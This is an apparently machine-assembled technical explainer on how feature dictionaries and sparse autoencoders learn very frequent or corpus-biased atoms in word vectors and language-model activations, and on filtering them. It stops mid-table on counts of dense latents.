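# Frequency and corpus-bias artifacts in learned feature dictionaries, and how to filter them out

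## What a feature dictionary is and how its atoms get their meaning

A language model turns each token it reads (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers that each layer of the model then changes. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers can instead interpret the atoms of a feature dictionary, which are a learned set of vectors. Each of the model's vectors can be approximated by a weighted sum of a few atoms. Researchers read the atoms as the concepts the model uses, often with good reason. But some atoms are active on a large share of all text, and others exist because some material is overrepresented in the training text. Both kinds can be mistaken for concepts.

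In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied atom 7541 in a dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They studied it together with atom 2009, which points in nearly the opposite direction. At least one of the two is active on more than a fifth of all tokens. The researchers showed another language model five passages from the same text on which atom 7541 was active, and asked it to explain the atom. The explanation was the band Greta Van Fleet for one text, trauma and its effect on children's mental health for another, and the *Beautiful Creatures* books for a third. When the passages came from different texts, the explanations were vague. A typical one was "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

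Such an atom might stand for a property so abstract that nobody has a word for it. It might be a slot that the model fills with whatever the current text is about, as Sun and colleagues suspect. It might also be a by-product of training the dictionary, or the explanations might be due entirely to the choice of five passages from one text. To tell these possibilities apart, we need to know how a dictionary is trained and how its atoms get their labels.

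### Sparse coding and sparse autoencoders

The older kind of dictionary takes word vectors as its material. A word embedding assigns each word of a vocabulary one vector, computed from the company the word keeps in a corpus, so that *tie* has a single vector for the garment, the drawn match and the piece of wire. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that this vector is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for the separate senses, and they used sparse coding to recover the parts. Given the word vectors $v_w$, sparse coding looks for atoms $A_1, \dots, A_m$ and coefficients $\alpha_{w,j}$ that minimise

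$$\sum_w \Big\| v_w - \sum_{j=1}^{m} \alpha_{w,j} A_j \Big\|_2^2, \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ of } \alpha_{w,1}, \dots, \alpha_{w,m} \text{ nonzero for each word } w.$$

Here $m$ is the number of atoms, each atom has length one, $\alpha_{w,j}$ is the amount of atom $j$ in word $w$, and the expression inside the bars is the part of the word's vector that the atoms don't reconstruct. With $k = 1$, every word belongs to one atom, as in ordinary clustering. With a larger $k$, the clusters overlap, so a word with several senses can belong to several of them. No known method is guaranteed to find the best solution, so in practice an algorithm alternates between improving the coefficients and the atoms.

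Arora and colleagues used 300-dimensional word vectors from a Wikipedia corpus of 3 billion tokens and settled on about 2,000 atoms, with at most five per word ($k = 5$). They stopped at five because a word's squared coefficients add up to at most roughly the squared length of its vector. If a word has many coefficients, some must be small, and the atoms with small coefficients look no different from noise. An atom can therefore help reconstruct a word's vector without representing any sense of the word.

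A language model poses a larger problem, because it produces a new vector for every occurrence of every token. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) copes with this by learning a small network that computes the coefficients in one pass. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, with $\sigma$ standing for whichever activation function one picks,

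$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z).$$

The vector $x$, with $d$ entries, comes from the model, most often from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. The encoder is the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ with its offset $b_{\text{enc}}$; $b_{\text{pre}}$ is an offset that the network subtracts at the start and adds back at the end. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero and leaves $z$, a list of $n$ coefficients. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ multiplies each coefficient by a vector of its own and sums the results into the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. A latent is one entry of $z$ together with its decoder vector, and it is the SAE's kind of atom. Training lowers the loss $\mathcal{L}$, in which $S(z)$ is a penalty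 on activity and $\lambda$ its price. Three versions are common:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty sets negative values to zero and takes for $S(z)$ the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and zeroes the rest, which makes a penalty unnecessary.
- JumpReLU zeroes every value below a threshold that the SAE learns for the latent, usually with a penalty on the number of active latents.

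The number of latents usually exceeds $d$, often by a large factor. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues went up to 16 million on GPT-4. Bricken and colleagues preferred SAEs to the classic algorithms partly because SAEs scale better. They also worried that the classic algorithms might be strong enough to recover structure that the model itself can't read out. An SAE is less likely to do that because it is about as simple as a layer of the model. But the loss rewards reconstructing $x$ and doesn't measure what the model later does with it, so an SAE can still learn features that the model doesn't use.

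### Activation frequency and L0

The activation frequency, or density, of an atom is the share of inputs on which its coefficient is nonzero. Over $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ the frequency of latent $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[z_i(x_t) \neq 0\big],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the latent is active and as 0 otherwise. By common convention an atom is dense if $p_i$ is above 0.1. L0 is the average number of atoms active per input. One obtains it by counting the active latents on each token and averaging over tokens; counting the active tokens of each latent first and then adding up the latents gives the same total, so

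$$L_0 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[z_i(x_t) \neq 0\big] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i .$$

The frequencies of a dictionary's latents add up to its L0, the mean number of latents active per token. The smaller dictionaries of Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, have 16,384 latents for each layer, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 425,984 of them over the 26 layers of the 2B model. If one such dictionary has an L0 of 80, the mean frequency is 80/16,384, or about 0.5%. Suppose twenty of its latents are each active on 30% of tokens, about sixty times the mean. Together they make up 20 × 0.3 = 6 of the 80 latents active on an average token, so about one latent in eight hundred accounts for 7.5% of all activity. A TopK SAE activates exactly $k$ latents on every token, so each dense latent that is active leaves room for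 one fewer of the rarer latents.

When a dictionary is learned from word vectors, each word in the vocabulary is one input, no matter how often it occurs in text. With 2,000 atoms and at most five nonzero coefficients per word, an atom is used for at most 0.25% of the vocabulary on average.

The frequency $p_i$ counts every nonzero coefficient, however weak. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, Gao and colleagues repeatedly found a latent that marks the first position of a text but is active on about 30% of tokens. Their texts were 64 tokens long, so only about 1.6% of tokens were in first position. Nearly all of the latent's activations were weak and occurred at other positions, and Gao and colleagues took these for interference. $p_i$ also depends on the text sample, so a latent for Arabic script will look rare in English newspapers and dense in Egyptian ones.

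### How an atom gets a label

Neither procedure attaches a name to anything. What comes out is a numbered list of directions, and people supply the meaning afterwards.

The usual way to interpret an atom in a dictionary of word vectors is to look up the words whose vectors lie closest to it. In the dictionary of Arora and colleagues, atom 825 has *instagram*, *twitter* and *facebook* as neighbours, and atom 616 has *membrane*, *mitochondria* and *cytosol*. Their theory justifies this method because it predicts that the words nearest to a direction are the ones most likely to occur when a text is "about" that direction. The results are not always sensible. The five atoms for *tie* include ones for clothing, goalless matches and electrical wiring, but also one with the neighbours *operatic*, *soprano* and *mezzo*. The last atom or two of a word are often mistakes. Arora and colleagues dropped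 around 100 atoms because very many words used them or no word lay close by.

An SAE latent responds to tokens in context, so it has no fixed list of neighbours. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the two usual ways to interpret one: find the inputs that activate it most, or change the model's activations along its decoder vector and observe the effect. Most labels start from top-activating examples, which are easy to collect and read but can make the latent look more specific than it is. For example, Bricken and colleagues examined a latent that responds to Arabic script. Where its coefficient is above 5, 98% of the tokens are Arabic script, but where it is barely active only 25% are. The Arabic label is still reasonable, because most of the latent's total activation falls on Arabic. By contrast, Gao and colleagues describe a GPT-2 latent, active on about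 20% of tokens, whose top examples are nearly all repetitive sequences such as dates, chapter numbers and chess notation. A random sample of the tokens that activate it usually looks like unrelated text, so a "repetition" label based on the top examples would describe only a small part of what it does.

Nobody can read examples for millions of latents, so a language model often reads some examples of each and writes an explanation. A model given only the explanation then predicts where the latent will be active, and the explanation is scored by how well the predictions match the actual activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which already treated the weights of an SAE as a "feature dictionary", used scores of this type from OpenAI. A high score is weaker evidence than it seems. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that was active at the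 end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "all instances of *stop*" scored well, although it also covers many cases in which the unit is inactive. The score depended far more on recall (how many of the active tokens the explanation covers) than on precision (how many of the tokens it covers are active). This makes it easy to find a broad explanation that scores well for a dense atom.

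### Three sources of artifact

An artifact is an atom, or an atom's label, that comes from the training method, the corpus or the way the atom is interpreted rather than from a concept in the model. The remedies depend on the source, so it helps to distinguish the sources, even though more than one can affect the same atom.

Training can produce artifacts even when the data is good. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained TopK SAEs on the same text from different random starting points. They ranked the latents by importance, measured by how much the model's predictions worsen when a latent is set to zero, and counted two latents as a match if their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, the most important latents matched across runs less often than random ones did. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another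 run, compared with about 27 of 50 picked at random. The cause is a single direction in the model's activations that carries 97% of their variance. A TopK SAE can reconstruct this direction from one aligned atom, or from several partly aligned atoms whose other components cancel out, with the same loss. The atoms that represent the direction therefore depend on the run's starting point. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the size of the coefficients, the share of top-50 latents with a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error barely changed.

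Corpus skew, the over- or under-representation of topics, formats, sources or duplicates, has more than one way in, since one body of text trains the model, another may train the dictionary, and a further one may supply the examples for the labels. In word vectors its effect is explicit. Under the assumptions of Arora and colleagues, a word with two senses that occur $f_1$ and $f_2$ times in the corpus has the vector

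$$v_w \approx \frac{f_1}{f_1 + f_2}\, v_{s_1} + \frac{f_2}{f_1 + f_2}\, v_{s_2},$$

where $v_{s_1}$ and $v_{s_2}$ are the vectors that the senses would have if each were a word of its own. If nine in ten uses of *tie* came from match reports, the sporting sense would weigh nine times as much as the garment. For SAEs Bricken and colleagues raised a different worry: because an SAE learns from activations alone, its latents could in principle reflect structure in the data that has no bearing on what the network does. Skew in the text that trained the model itself is a less clear case. A model that has read a boilerplate licence a million times may well devote a direction to it, and an atom that recovers this direction is a correct finding about the model, however dull.

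An atom can be mislabelled even when the atom itself is sound. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) takes the latents that rank highest as candidates for "reasoning" and measures how much of each one's total activation falls on its 30 strongest tokens. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of these latents had more than half of their activation on those tokens. Such a latent may well respond to a short list of words that happen to be frequent in reasoned prose. Concentration alone does not refute the "reasoning" label, since a concept can be closely tied to particular words, but the label needs better support than a set of examples full of those words. Concentration also varies with the choice of text. For the same model and layer, it was generally lower on one dataset of reasoning texts than on the other.

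### The test for an atom

In each of these cases, we need to know whether the atom tracks something the model represents and uses, even on text unlike the examples in which someone found it. Bricken and colleagues similarly required a description of an atom to hold on diverse data, including inputs constructed to challenge it, and to agree with the atom's effects on later computation.

Their Arabic latent passes these checks. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. Over 40 million tokens, the latent's activity has a correlation of 0.74 with an independent score for Arabic script. Removing it from the model's activations made the predictions of Arabic tokens worse. The SAE's training could not have selected for this effect, because it did not use the model's output. Bricken and colleagues also trained a second model from a different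 random start and found a counterpart whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first latent. This last check matters because Delisle and Tan found that removing unrepeatable latents also did harm, apparently by upsetting the cancellation among the remaining latents. Harm on removal therefore does not by itself show that the model uses what an atom seems to represent.

For a dictionary of word vectors, "use" has to mean something weaker, because no network comes after the vectors. Arora and colleagues tested whether atoms help pick a word's true senses from a list of twenty. They reached 65% precision and 75% recall, about the level of non-native English speakers.

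Sun and colleagues had Gemma 2 2B continue a text while they pushed its activations towards atom 7541 or its opposite, atom 2009. A language model then judged which atom's passages the continuation resembled. The judge could not decide in 4.3% of cases when the passages came from the same text, compared with 71.1% when they came from other texts. The label "Greta Van Fleet" is therefore an artifact of interpretation that holds in only one text. The atom may still be a real feature of the model, since pushing activations along it can steer the continuation towards the text's subject. Sun and colleagues concede that it could be a general property that nobody knows how to describe, and researchers still dispute how many dense latents are features of the model and how many are noise.

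## Filtering overused atoms in dictionaries of word vectors

Researchers were discarding atoms from feature dictionaries years before they trained sparse autoencoders on language models. In the main text of their 2016 preprint, Arora and colleagues report discarding around 100 atoms but give no cut-off. In the appendix, they give a cut-off, report a larger number of deletions, and describe a second test unrelated to overuse.

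### How Arora and colleagues built and pruned their dictionary

They first counted how often words occur near each other in Wikipedia, ignoring words with fewer than 1,000 occurrences. This left 68,430 words, though the main text gives the figure as about 60,000. They then found the atoms with k-SVD, a standard sparse-coding algorithm that starts with randomly picked word vectors as its atoms and, at each update, refits every atom to the words that currently use it. If thousands of words use an atom, it ends up pointing towards whatever those words have in common, which need not be a topic.

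The atoms depend on the random start, so Arora and colleagues ran the algorithm five times with 2,000 atoms each. About two thirds of the atoms in one run had a near-duplicate in the others, with an inner product above 0.85. Atoms that similar tend to have the same ten nearest words. Merging the runs and removing duplicates gave a dictionary about as large as one from a single run, which they took as a sign that 2,000 was roughly the right number. Later researchers have also used agreement between runs to filter SAE latents.

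Arora and colleagues also dropped unstable atoms, which the appendix defines as those that have no inner product above 0.2 with any atom in the other runs. That threshold is so low that, by a rough calculation, a random direction would pass nearly nine times in ten. Two random directions in 300 dimensions typically have an inner product of around 0.06 in size, but each atom is compared with 8,000 atoms from the other four runs. If almost every atom had passed, the merged dictionary would have had more than 4,000 atoms, but it had 2,376. They probably applied a stricter rule than the printed one, so anyone who repeats the procedure has to choose a threshold.

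About a tenth of the merged atoms still looked meaningless. Arora and colleagues traced some of these to "systematic bias in the word vectors or the corpus", which they identified by the large number of words that used the atom. They removed the 25 atoms used by the most words. A second test removed atoms whose nearest words did not resemble each other, leaving 2,095 atoms. Of the 281 atoms deleted in total, only 25 were removed for overuse.

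Those 25 atoms had all survived the comparison between runs. This is expected because all five runs used the same word vectors and so shared any bias in them. Comparing runs can reveal atoms that depend on the random start, but not bad atoms that the data produces every time.

### What "overused" means in numbers

With a vocabulary of 60,000 words, 2,000 atoms and at most five atoms per word, the average atom is used by at most 60,000 × 5 / 2,000 = 150 words, or 0.25% of the vocabulary. The appendix's exact counts (68,430 words and 2,376 atoms) give 144. An atom used by 1,500 words would be at ten times the average, but that is still only about 2% of the vocabulary.

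The 10% convention for dense SAE latents would be a much more extreme standard here. An atom used by 10% of the vocabulary would appear in 6,843 words' representations, nearly fifty times the average. Twenty-five such atoms would fill half the slots allowed by the limit of five atoms per word. Arora and colleagues don't report how many words used each atom they removed, so those atoms may or may not have been that widely used.

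They also don't say whether usage dropped sharply after the 25th atom. If it didn't, the choice of 25 is arbitrary, because a cut-off by rank removes 25 atoms from any dictionary, however many are bad. A cut-off at some multiple of average usage would at least adapt to the dictionary, although someone would still have to read the atoms near the cut-off.

The second test catches atoms that few words use. Arora and colleagues give the examples of an atom whose neighbours were the user names of Wikipedia editors and one whose neighbours were the surnames of people called Albert. The surnames lie near the atom because they all occur next to *Albert*, but the people have little else in common. If two surnames each have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the atom and are otherwise unrelated, their similarity to each other is only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. They would fail the requirement that Arora and colleagues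 initially used in a closely related procedure for building coherent word groups, where each word needed a similarity of at least 0.45 with about 70% of the others in its group.

Whether the Albert atom is an artifact depends on what the dictionary is for. Arora and colleagues wanted word senses, and the atom is useless as one. But it may describe the vectors accurately, since these surnames do share a neighbour in Wikipedia. A coherence test can also delete an atom that represents a genuine but narrow property, if the words with that property differ in everything else.

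### A penalty for senses that resemble everything

Arora and colleagues also made a softer correction in their test of word senses, which they liken to a police lineup because the true senses stand among senses of other words. A list $L$ of eight related words stands for each sense. If $U$ is the matrix whose rows are the vectors of those eight words, then $\|Ua\|$ is large when atom $a$ has large inner products with them. The appendix scores atom $a$ of word $w$ against the sense $L$ by

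$$\text{score}(a, L) = \Big(\|Ua\| - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a' \in A} \|Ua'\|\Big) + \Big(\|Uv_w\| - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w' \in V} \|Uv_{w'}\|\Big),$$

where $A$ is the set of all atoms and $V$ the vocabulary. The first bracket measures how much closer the sense is to this atom than to an average atom. The second makes the same comparison for the word.

Suppose an atom has a raw similarity of 1.5 with a sense whose list contains general words such as *one*, *person* and *back*, and 1.3 with a sense that has a more specialised list. If the averages over all atoms are 1.2 and 0.6, subtracting them leaves 0.3 and 0.7, so the specialised sense scores higher.

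The averages in this formula depend on $L$, not on $a$. They lower the score of a sense that resembles every atom, but an atom that resembles every sense keeps its advantage. Penalising such an atom would require subtracting its own average over many senses. The correction therefore doesn't replace the deletion of overused atoms. Arora and colleagues don't report how the lineup results would change without the deletions, so their work doesn't show how much the filter helped.

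### Why word vectors carry frequency

An overused atom has to come from something that thousands of word vectors share. Word frequency is an obvious candidate, because the training objective puts it there. Arora and colleagues chose their vectors to minimise

$$\sum_{w,w'} X_{w,w'}\big(\log X_{w,w'} - \|v_w + v_{w'}\|^2 - C\big)^2,$$

where $X_{w,w'}$ is the number of times that $w$ and $w'$ occur near each other and $C$ is a constant. The squared length expands to $\|v_w\|^2 + \|v_{w'}\|^2 + 2\,v_w \cdot v_{w'}$. A common word has high counts with a great many other words, and a long vector is a simple way to fit them all. If frequency affected only the length, it would do little harm to a dictionary, since atoms are directions. But it affects direction as well.

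The evidence for this comes from Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*. They found that the vectors of all words share a common component, their mean $\mu$, and vary mostly along the same few directions. One finds these directions by principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the vectors vary along them. A word's position along the top two is visibly related to how common the word is. Mu and Viswanath proposed removing both the mean and the top $D$ directions $u_1, \dots, u_D$:

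$$v'(w) = v(w) - \mu - \sum_{i=1}^{D} \big(u_i^\top v(w)\big)\, u_i.$$

$D$ is the only setting that needs tuning, and they report consistent improvements from the procedure. *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) explains why it helps. The cosine similarity of two words is a sum with one term for each principal direction. If the leading terms reflect frequency, two words with different meanings can look similar because they are equally common.

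Deleting an atom from the dictionary is different from removing its direction from the word vectors. After Arora and colleagues removed the bad atoms, they encoded every word again with at most five of the remaining 2,095. The direction of a deleted atom was still present in the word vectors, so the algorithm had to approximate it with other atoms or leave it in the error. Removing the direction from the vectors first avoids this, but it also removes anything else that lies along it.

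How much useful information this filtering removes depends on whether frequency is separate from meaning. The argument for removal in the 2018 paper on conceptor negation is that frequency is "arguably" unrelated to what words mean. Arora and colleagues assumed the opposite in their lineup test. Before scoring, they dropped atoms with small coefficients, setting the threshold at about 0.1 for the most frequent word and 0.3 for the rarest, on the grounds that frequent words tend to have more meanings.

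### Grammar, stop words and smoothing

In the 2018 journal version, Arora and colleagues offered an explanation for the meaningless atoms. Grammar and stop words (very common words such as *the* and *of*) produce co-occurrences that no topic accounts for, so their model of text needs extra "smoothing" terms. Arora, Liang and Ma had added such terms in a 2017 paper on sentence vectors, *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Sentence Embeddings*. In their model the probability of word $w$ under topic $c$ is

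$$\Pr[w \mid c] = \alpha\, p(w) + (1-\alpha)\, \frac{\exp(\tilde{c} \cdot v_w)}{Z}, \qquad \tilde{c} = \beta c_0 + (1-\beta)\, c.$$

Here $p(w)$ is the word's overall frequency, $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are mixing weights. The first term lets a common word appear whatever the topic. The vector $c_0$ is a direction shared by all topics, which Arora, Liang and Ma associated with syntax.

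The model leads to smooth inverse frequency (SIF) weighting. This method represents a sentence by averaging its word vectors with weights $a/(a + p(w))$, where $a$ is a small constant and $p(w)$ is the word's frequency, and then removing the direction that the sentence vectors have most in common. With $a = 0.001$, a word that makes up 5% of all text gets a weight of about 0.02, and a word that occurs once in 100,000 words gets 0.99.

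Stop words plausibly explain the overused atoms, but only if they affect the vectors of thousands of other words. Arora and colleagues counted how many vocabulary entries use each atom, and *the* is a single entry however often it appears in the corpus. There are at most a few hundred stop words, so an atom that only they used would not have an unusual number of users. The shared mean and the frequency directions that Mu and Viswanath found are the kind of effect on other words' vectors that would be needed.

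A direct test would be to remove those directions, refit the dictionary and check whether the overused atoms disappear. The 2016 preprint doesn't report this experiment, so the evidence for the explanation is circumstantial. The explanation also doesn't cover the user names and the Alberts, which come from Wikipedia's contents. A text model with better smoothing terms would still have to account for those co-occurrences.

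### Weighting words by frequency during fitting

k-SVD, as Arora and colleagues used it, counts each word of the vocabulary once. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, made the opposite choice. They learned 1,000 atoms, which they called word factors, from 300-dimensional vectors trained on Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. At each step they drew 100 word vectors in proportion to how often the words occur in text. Over 200,000 steps this comes to 20 million draws. A word that makes up 5% of text would fill about five places in every batch, while a word that occurs once in a million would turn up about twenty times in the whole of training.

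Most of the atoms had clear meanings, such as medicine, superlatives or countries, but Zhang and colleagues could not identify a meaning for slightly under 10% of them. Some of these were weakly active on more than 10% of the vocabulary, and others grouped only rare words or only frequent words, regardless of meaning. The researchers suspected that more effort would reveal meanings for some of these atoms, and that the rest might come from the sampling.

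The sparsity penalty may also have contributed. Zhang and colleagues set no limit on the number of atoms per word and instead penalized the total size of the coefficients. A small coefficient adds little to that penalty, so an atom can be weakly active on thousands of words and add only a small amount for each. Arora and colleagues allowed at most five atoms per word, and an atom with even a tiny coefficient counts as one of the five. The two dictionaries also use different word vectors, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the sampling.

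Frequency also affected how atoms were labeled. To name an atom, Zhang and colleagues multiplied each word's coefficient by the word's frequency and read the top words that together made up 20% of the total. This keeps rare words from determining the name, but a word a thousand times as common as another can outrank it with a hundredth of the coefficient. If an atom is weakly active across much of the vocabulary, its label may therefore describe a handful of common words.

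In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) tried to cancel the effect of word frequency. They used the output of every layer of BERT, a Google language model that produces a separate vector for each occurrence of a word, so *the* supplies a large share of the inputs. When updating the atoms, Yun and colleagues weighted each vector by $1/\sqrt{f}$, where $f$ is the frequency of its token, so that every word in the vocabulary would contribute equally.

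All words count equally if the weight multiplies the reconstruction error before squaring, because a word appears in proportion to $f$ and each appearance counts $1/f$. If the weight multiplies the squared error instead, a factor of $\sqrt{f}$ remains, and a word 10,000 times as common as another still counts 100 times as much. The printed formula doesn't show which version is meant, because it places the weights between the dictionary and the coefficients, where the matrix dimensions don't match.

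Yun and colleagues still found useful atoms with the weighting. One responds to *left* as a verb, and its activity alone distinguished the verb from other uses with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech. But they did not report a count of dense or unidentifiable atoms to compare with the 2019 count, so it is unclear whether the weighting reduced the number of such atoms.

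Reweighting also can't correct what is already in the word vectors. Zhang and colleagues found a "bedding" atom in the vector for *king* when the vectors came from Common Crawl, where king-size beds are a common subject. The atom was missing from *king* when the vectors came from Wikipedia, where *king* occurs with words for royalty more than thirty times as often as with words for bedding. They also found a "present tense" atom unusually active in *sing* in vectors from fastText, probably because fastText builds a word's vector partly from its letter sequences and *sing* ends in *-ing*. The bedding atom reflects a real use of *king*, but the tense atom is an error caused by how fastText makes vectors. Counting the words that use each atom would flag neither, because both atoms suit most of those words.

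### Discourse atoms in social science

Social scientists now use these dictionaries to find topics in large text collections. They call the atoms discourse atoms, after the theory of Arora and colleagues, and read each atom's nearest words as a topic. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) applied the method to 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, all mentioning artificial intelligence or a related term. They used the topics to plan 57 interview sessions, then used the interviews to interpret the topics.

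They did most of their screening before fitting the dictionary. They removed stop words, including Twitter-specific terms such as "rt", and joined frequent word pairs into single terms. From each newspaper article they kept only the text within two sentences of a search term, which cut the average length from 789 words to 84. Models fitted to the complete articles gave similar results but fewer topics specific to AI. After fitting, they labelled each atom, listed its five nearest words among those that occur at least 100 times, and published a selection of the atoms. Their methods section doesn't include a rule for removing overused atoms.

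Removing stop words fits the 2018 explanation of where such atoms come from, but it leaves other frequency effects in place. The rule of deleting the top 25 atoms would not have transferred well. Anthis and colleagues say that discourse atoms usually stay coherent up to 100 or 200 topics, and the rule would delete one in six atoms from a dictionary of 150.

Some published atoms show traces of the corpus. The neighbours of the "Banking" atom from Twitter include *jones_artwork* and *pages_and_creators*, and the five neighbours of an atom about campaigns against existential risk include *originally_appeared*, which looks like the standard note on a reprinted article. A minimum count of 100 removes rare misspellings and one-off names, but a phrase from a widely copied text passes easily because the copies raise its count. Anthis and colleagues were partly protected against misleading word lists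 because they also read the texts that best represented each topic, and their interviewees could bring up subjects the model had missed.

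## How training produces very frequent and very rare atoms

SAEs also learn overused atoms. Some latents are active on a tenth of all tokens or more, while others are active on almost none. The number of each depends largely on the rule meant to keep the SAE's activity sparse.

### What a frequent latent costs under each rule

Take a latent that is active on 90% of tokens. Under an L1 penalty, it adds $\lambda z$ to the loss on every token where its coefficient is $z$. Under an L0 penalty, which JumpReLU SAEs use, it adds $\lambda$ however large $z$ is. In a TopK SAE, it only takes up one of the $k$ slots on that token. The average costs per token for a small and a large typical coefficient are:

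| Rule | Cost on an active token | Average cost if $z = 0.5$ | Average cost if $z = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $\lambda z$ | $0.45\lambda$ | $4.5\lambda$ |
| L0 | $\lambda$ | $0.9\lambda$ | $0.9\lambda$ |
| TopK | one slot | 0.9 slots | 0.9 slots |

The penalty weight $\lambda$ differs between an L1 SAE and an L0 SAE, so the table allows comparisons along a row but not down a column. If a latent's coefficient becomes ten times larger, its penalty also becomes ten times larger under L1 but doesn't change under the other two rules.

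A larger coefficient also reduces the reconstruction error more. Suppose a token's vector has a component of size $a$ along the latent's decoder vector, and no other latent covers it. Leaving it out adds $a^2$ to the squared error, which is 0.25 for $a = 0.5$ and 25 for $a = 5$. With an L1 penalty, the loss is lowest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, so the SAE underestimates the coefficient, an effect called shrinkage. With an L0 penalty, the best coefficient is $a$, and including the component lowers the loss whenever $a > \sqrt{\lambda}$.

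The two penalties can be compared by setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 for L1 and 0.0625 for L0, since a component must then exceed 0.25 to be worth including under either one. For $a = 5$, the L1 penalty and the shrinkage error together cancel about 10% of the gain in reconstruction, while the L0 penalty cancels 0.25%. L1 penalizes a strong, frequent latent much more heavily than L0 does, but the latent is still well worth having.

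A component that is identical on every token needs no latent, because the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ can supply it without a penalty. A latent that is nearly always active is therefore useful only for the variation in its coefficient, but L1 penalises the whole coefficient. If the coefficient ranges from 4 to 6, moving four units into the offset leaves a range of 0 to 2 and reduces the average L1 penalty from $5\lambda$ to $\lambda$. The same change would barely affect an L0 penalty.

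The rules also differ in how they change a latent during training. An L1 penalty pushes the coefficient down with the same force $\lambda$ on every token where the latent is active. In a JumpReLU SAE, the L0 penalty acts only on the threshold $\theta_i$. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, derive the gradient of the average loss as

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) \;\big|\; \pi_i = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\, \rho_i(\theta_i),$$

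where $d_i$ is the latent's decoder vector, $\pi_i$ is its value before thresholding and $\rho_i$ is the probability density of that value. The first term in the large bracket is what the latent contributes to the reconstruction when it is only just active. If this is less than $\lambda$, the threshold rises. But the whole bracket is multiplied by $\rho_i(\theta_i)$, which measures how often the value lies right at the threshold. For a latent whose value is far above the threshold on nearly every token, this density is close to zero, so the penalty hardly moves the threshold even though the latent adds almost a full $\lambda$ to the loss on an average token.

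In a TopK SAE, only competition for the $k$ slots limits how often a latent fires. A latent with large coefficients keeps its slot, while a weak one often loses it. One slot is 5% of the total at $k = 20$ but only 1% at $k = 100$, where the displaced latent probably contributes little anyway.

Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of penalizing coefficients by size. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for February 2024, they replaced the L1 penalty with $(A/B)\tanh(Bz)$, where $A$ and $B$ are constants. This is close to the L1 penalty $Az$ for small coefficients $z$, but levels off at $A/B$ for large ones. With $A = B = 1$, the penalty is 0.46 for a coefficient of 0.5 and 1.00 for a coefficient of 5, compared with 0.5 and 5 under L1. The new SAEs preserved more of the model's performance at the same L0, but their latents were much harder to interpret. The researchers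 traced this to many more high-frequency latents than under L1, the most frequent of which were active on over 10% of tokens.

This result suggests that the L1 penalty on large coefficients suppresses dense latents, but it doesn't explain how. If only the total downward push on a latent mattered, a strong enough tanh penalty should have eliminated the dense latents. Jermyn and colleagues varied both constants over a wide range and didn't see this.

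### How common dense latents are

In June 2024, Cunningham and Conerly of Anthropic compared TopK SAEs, standard L1 SAEs and Gated SAEs. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, had designed the Gated SAE to avoid shrinkage. It computes one set of values to determine which latents are active and a second set for their coefficients, and applies the L1 penalty only to the first. A Gated SAE therefore still charges for size, but the charge doesn't directly shrink the coefficients. Cunningham and Conerly counted latents above two frequencies:

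| SAE | L0 | Latents above 1% of tokens | Latents above 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k = 50$ | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, $k = 20$ | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| Standard L1 | 38 | 13 | 360 |

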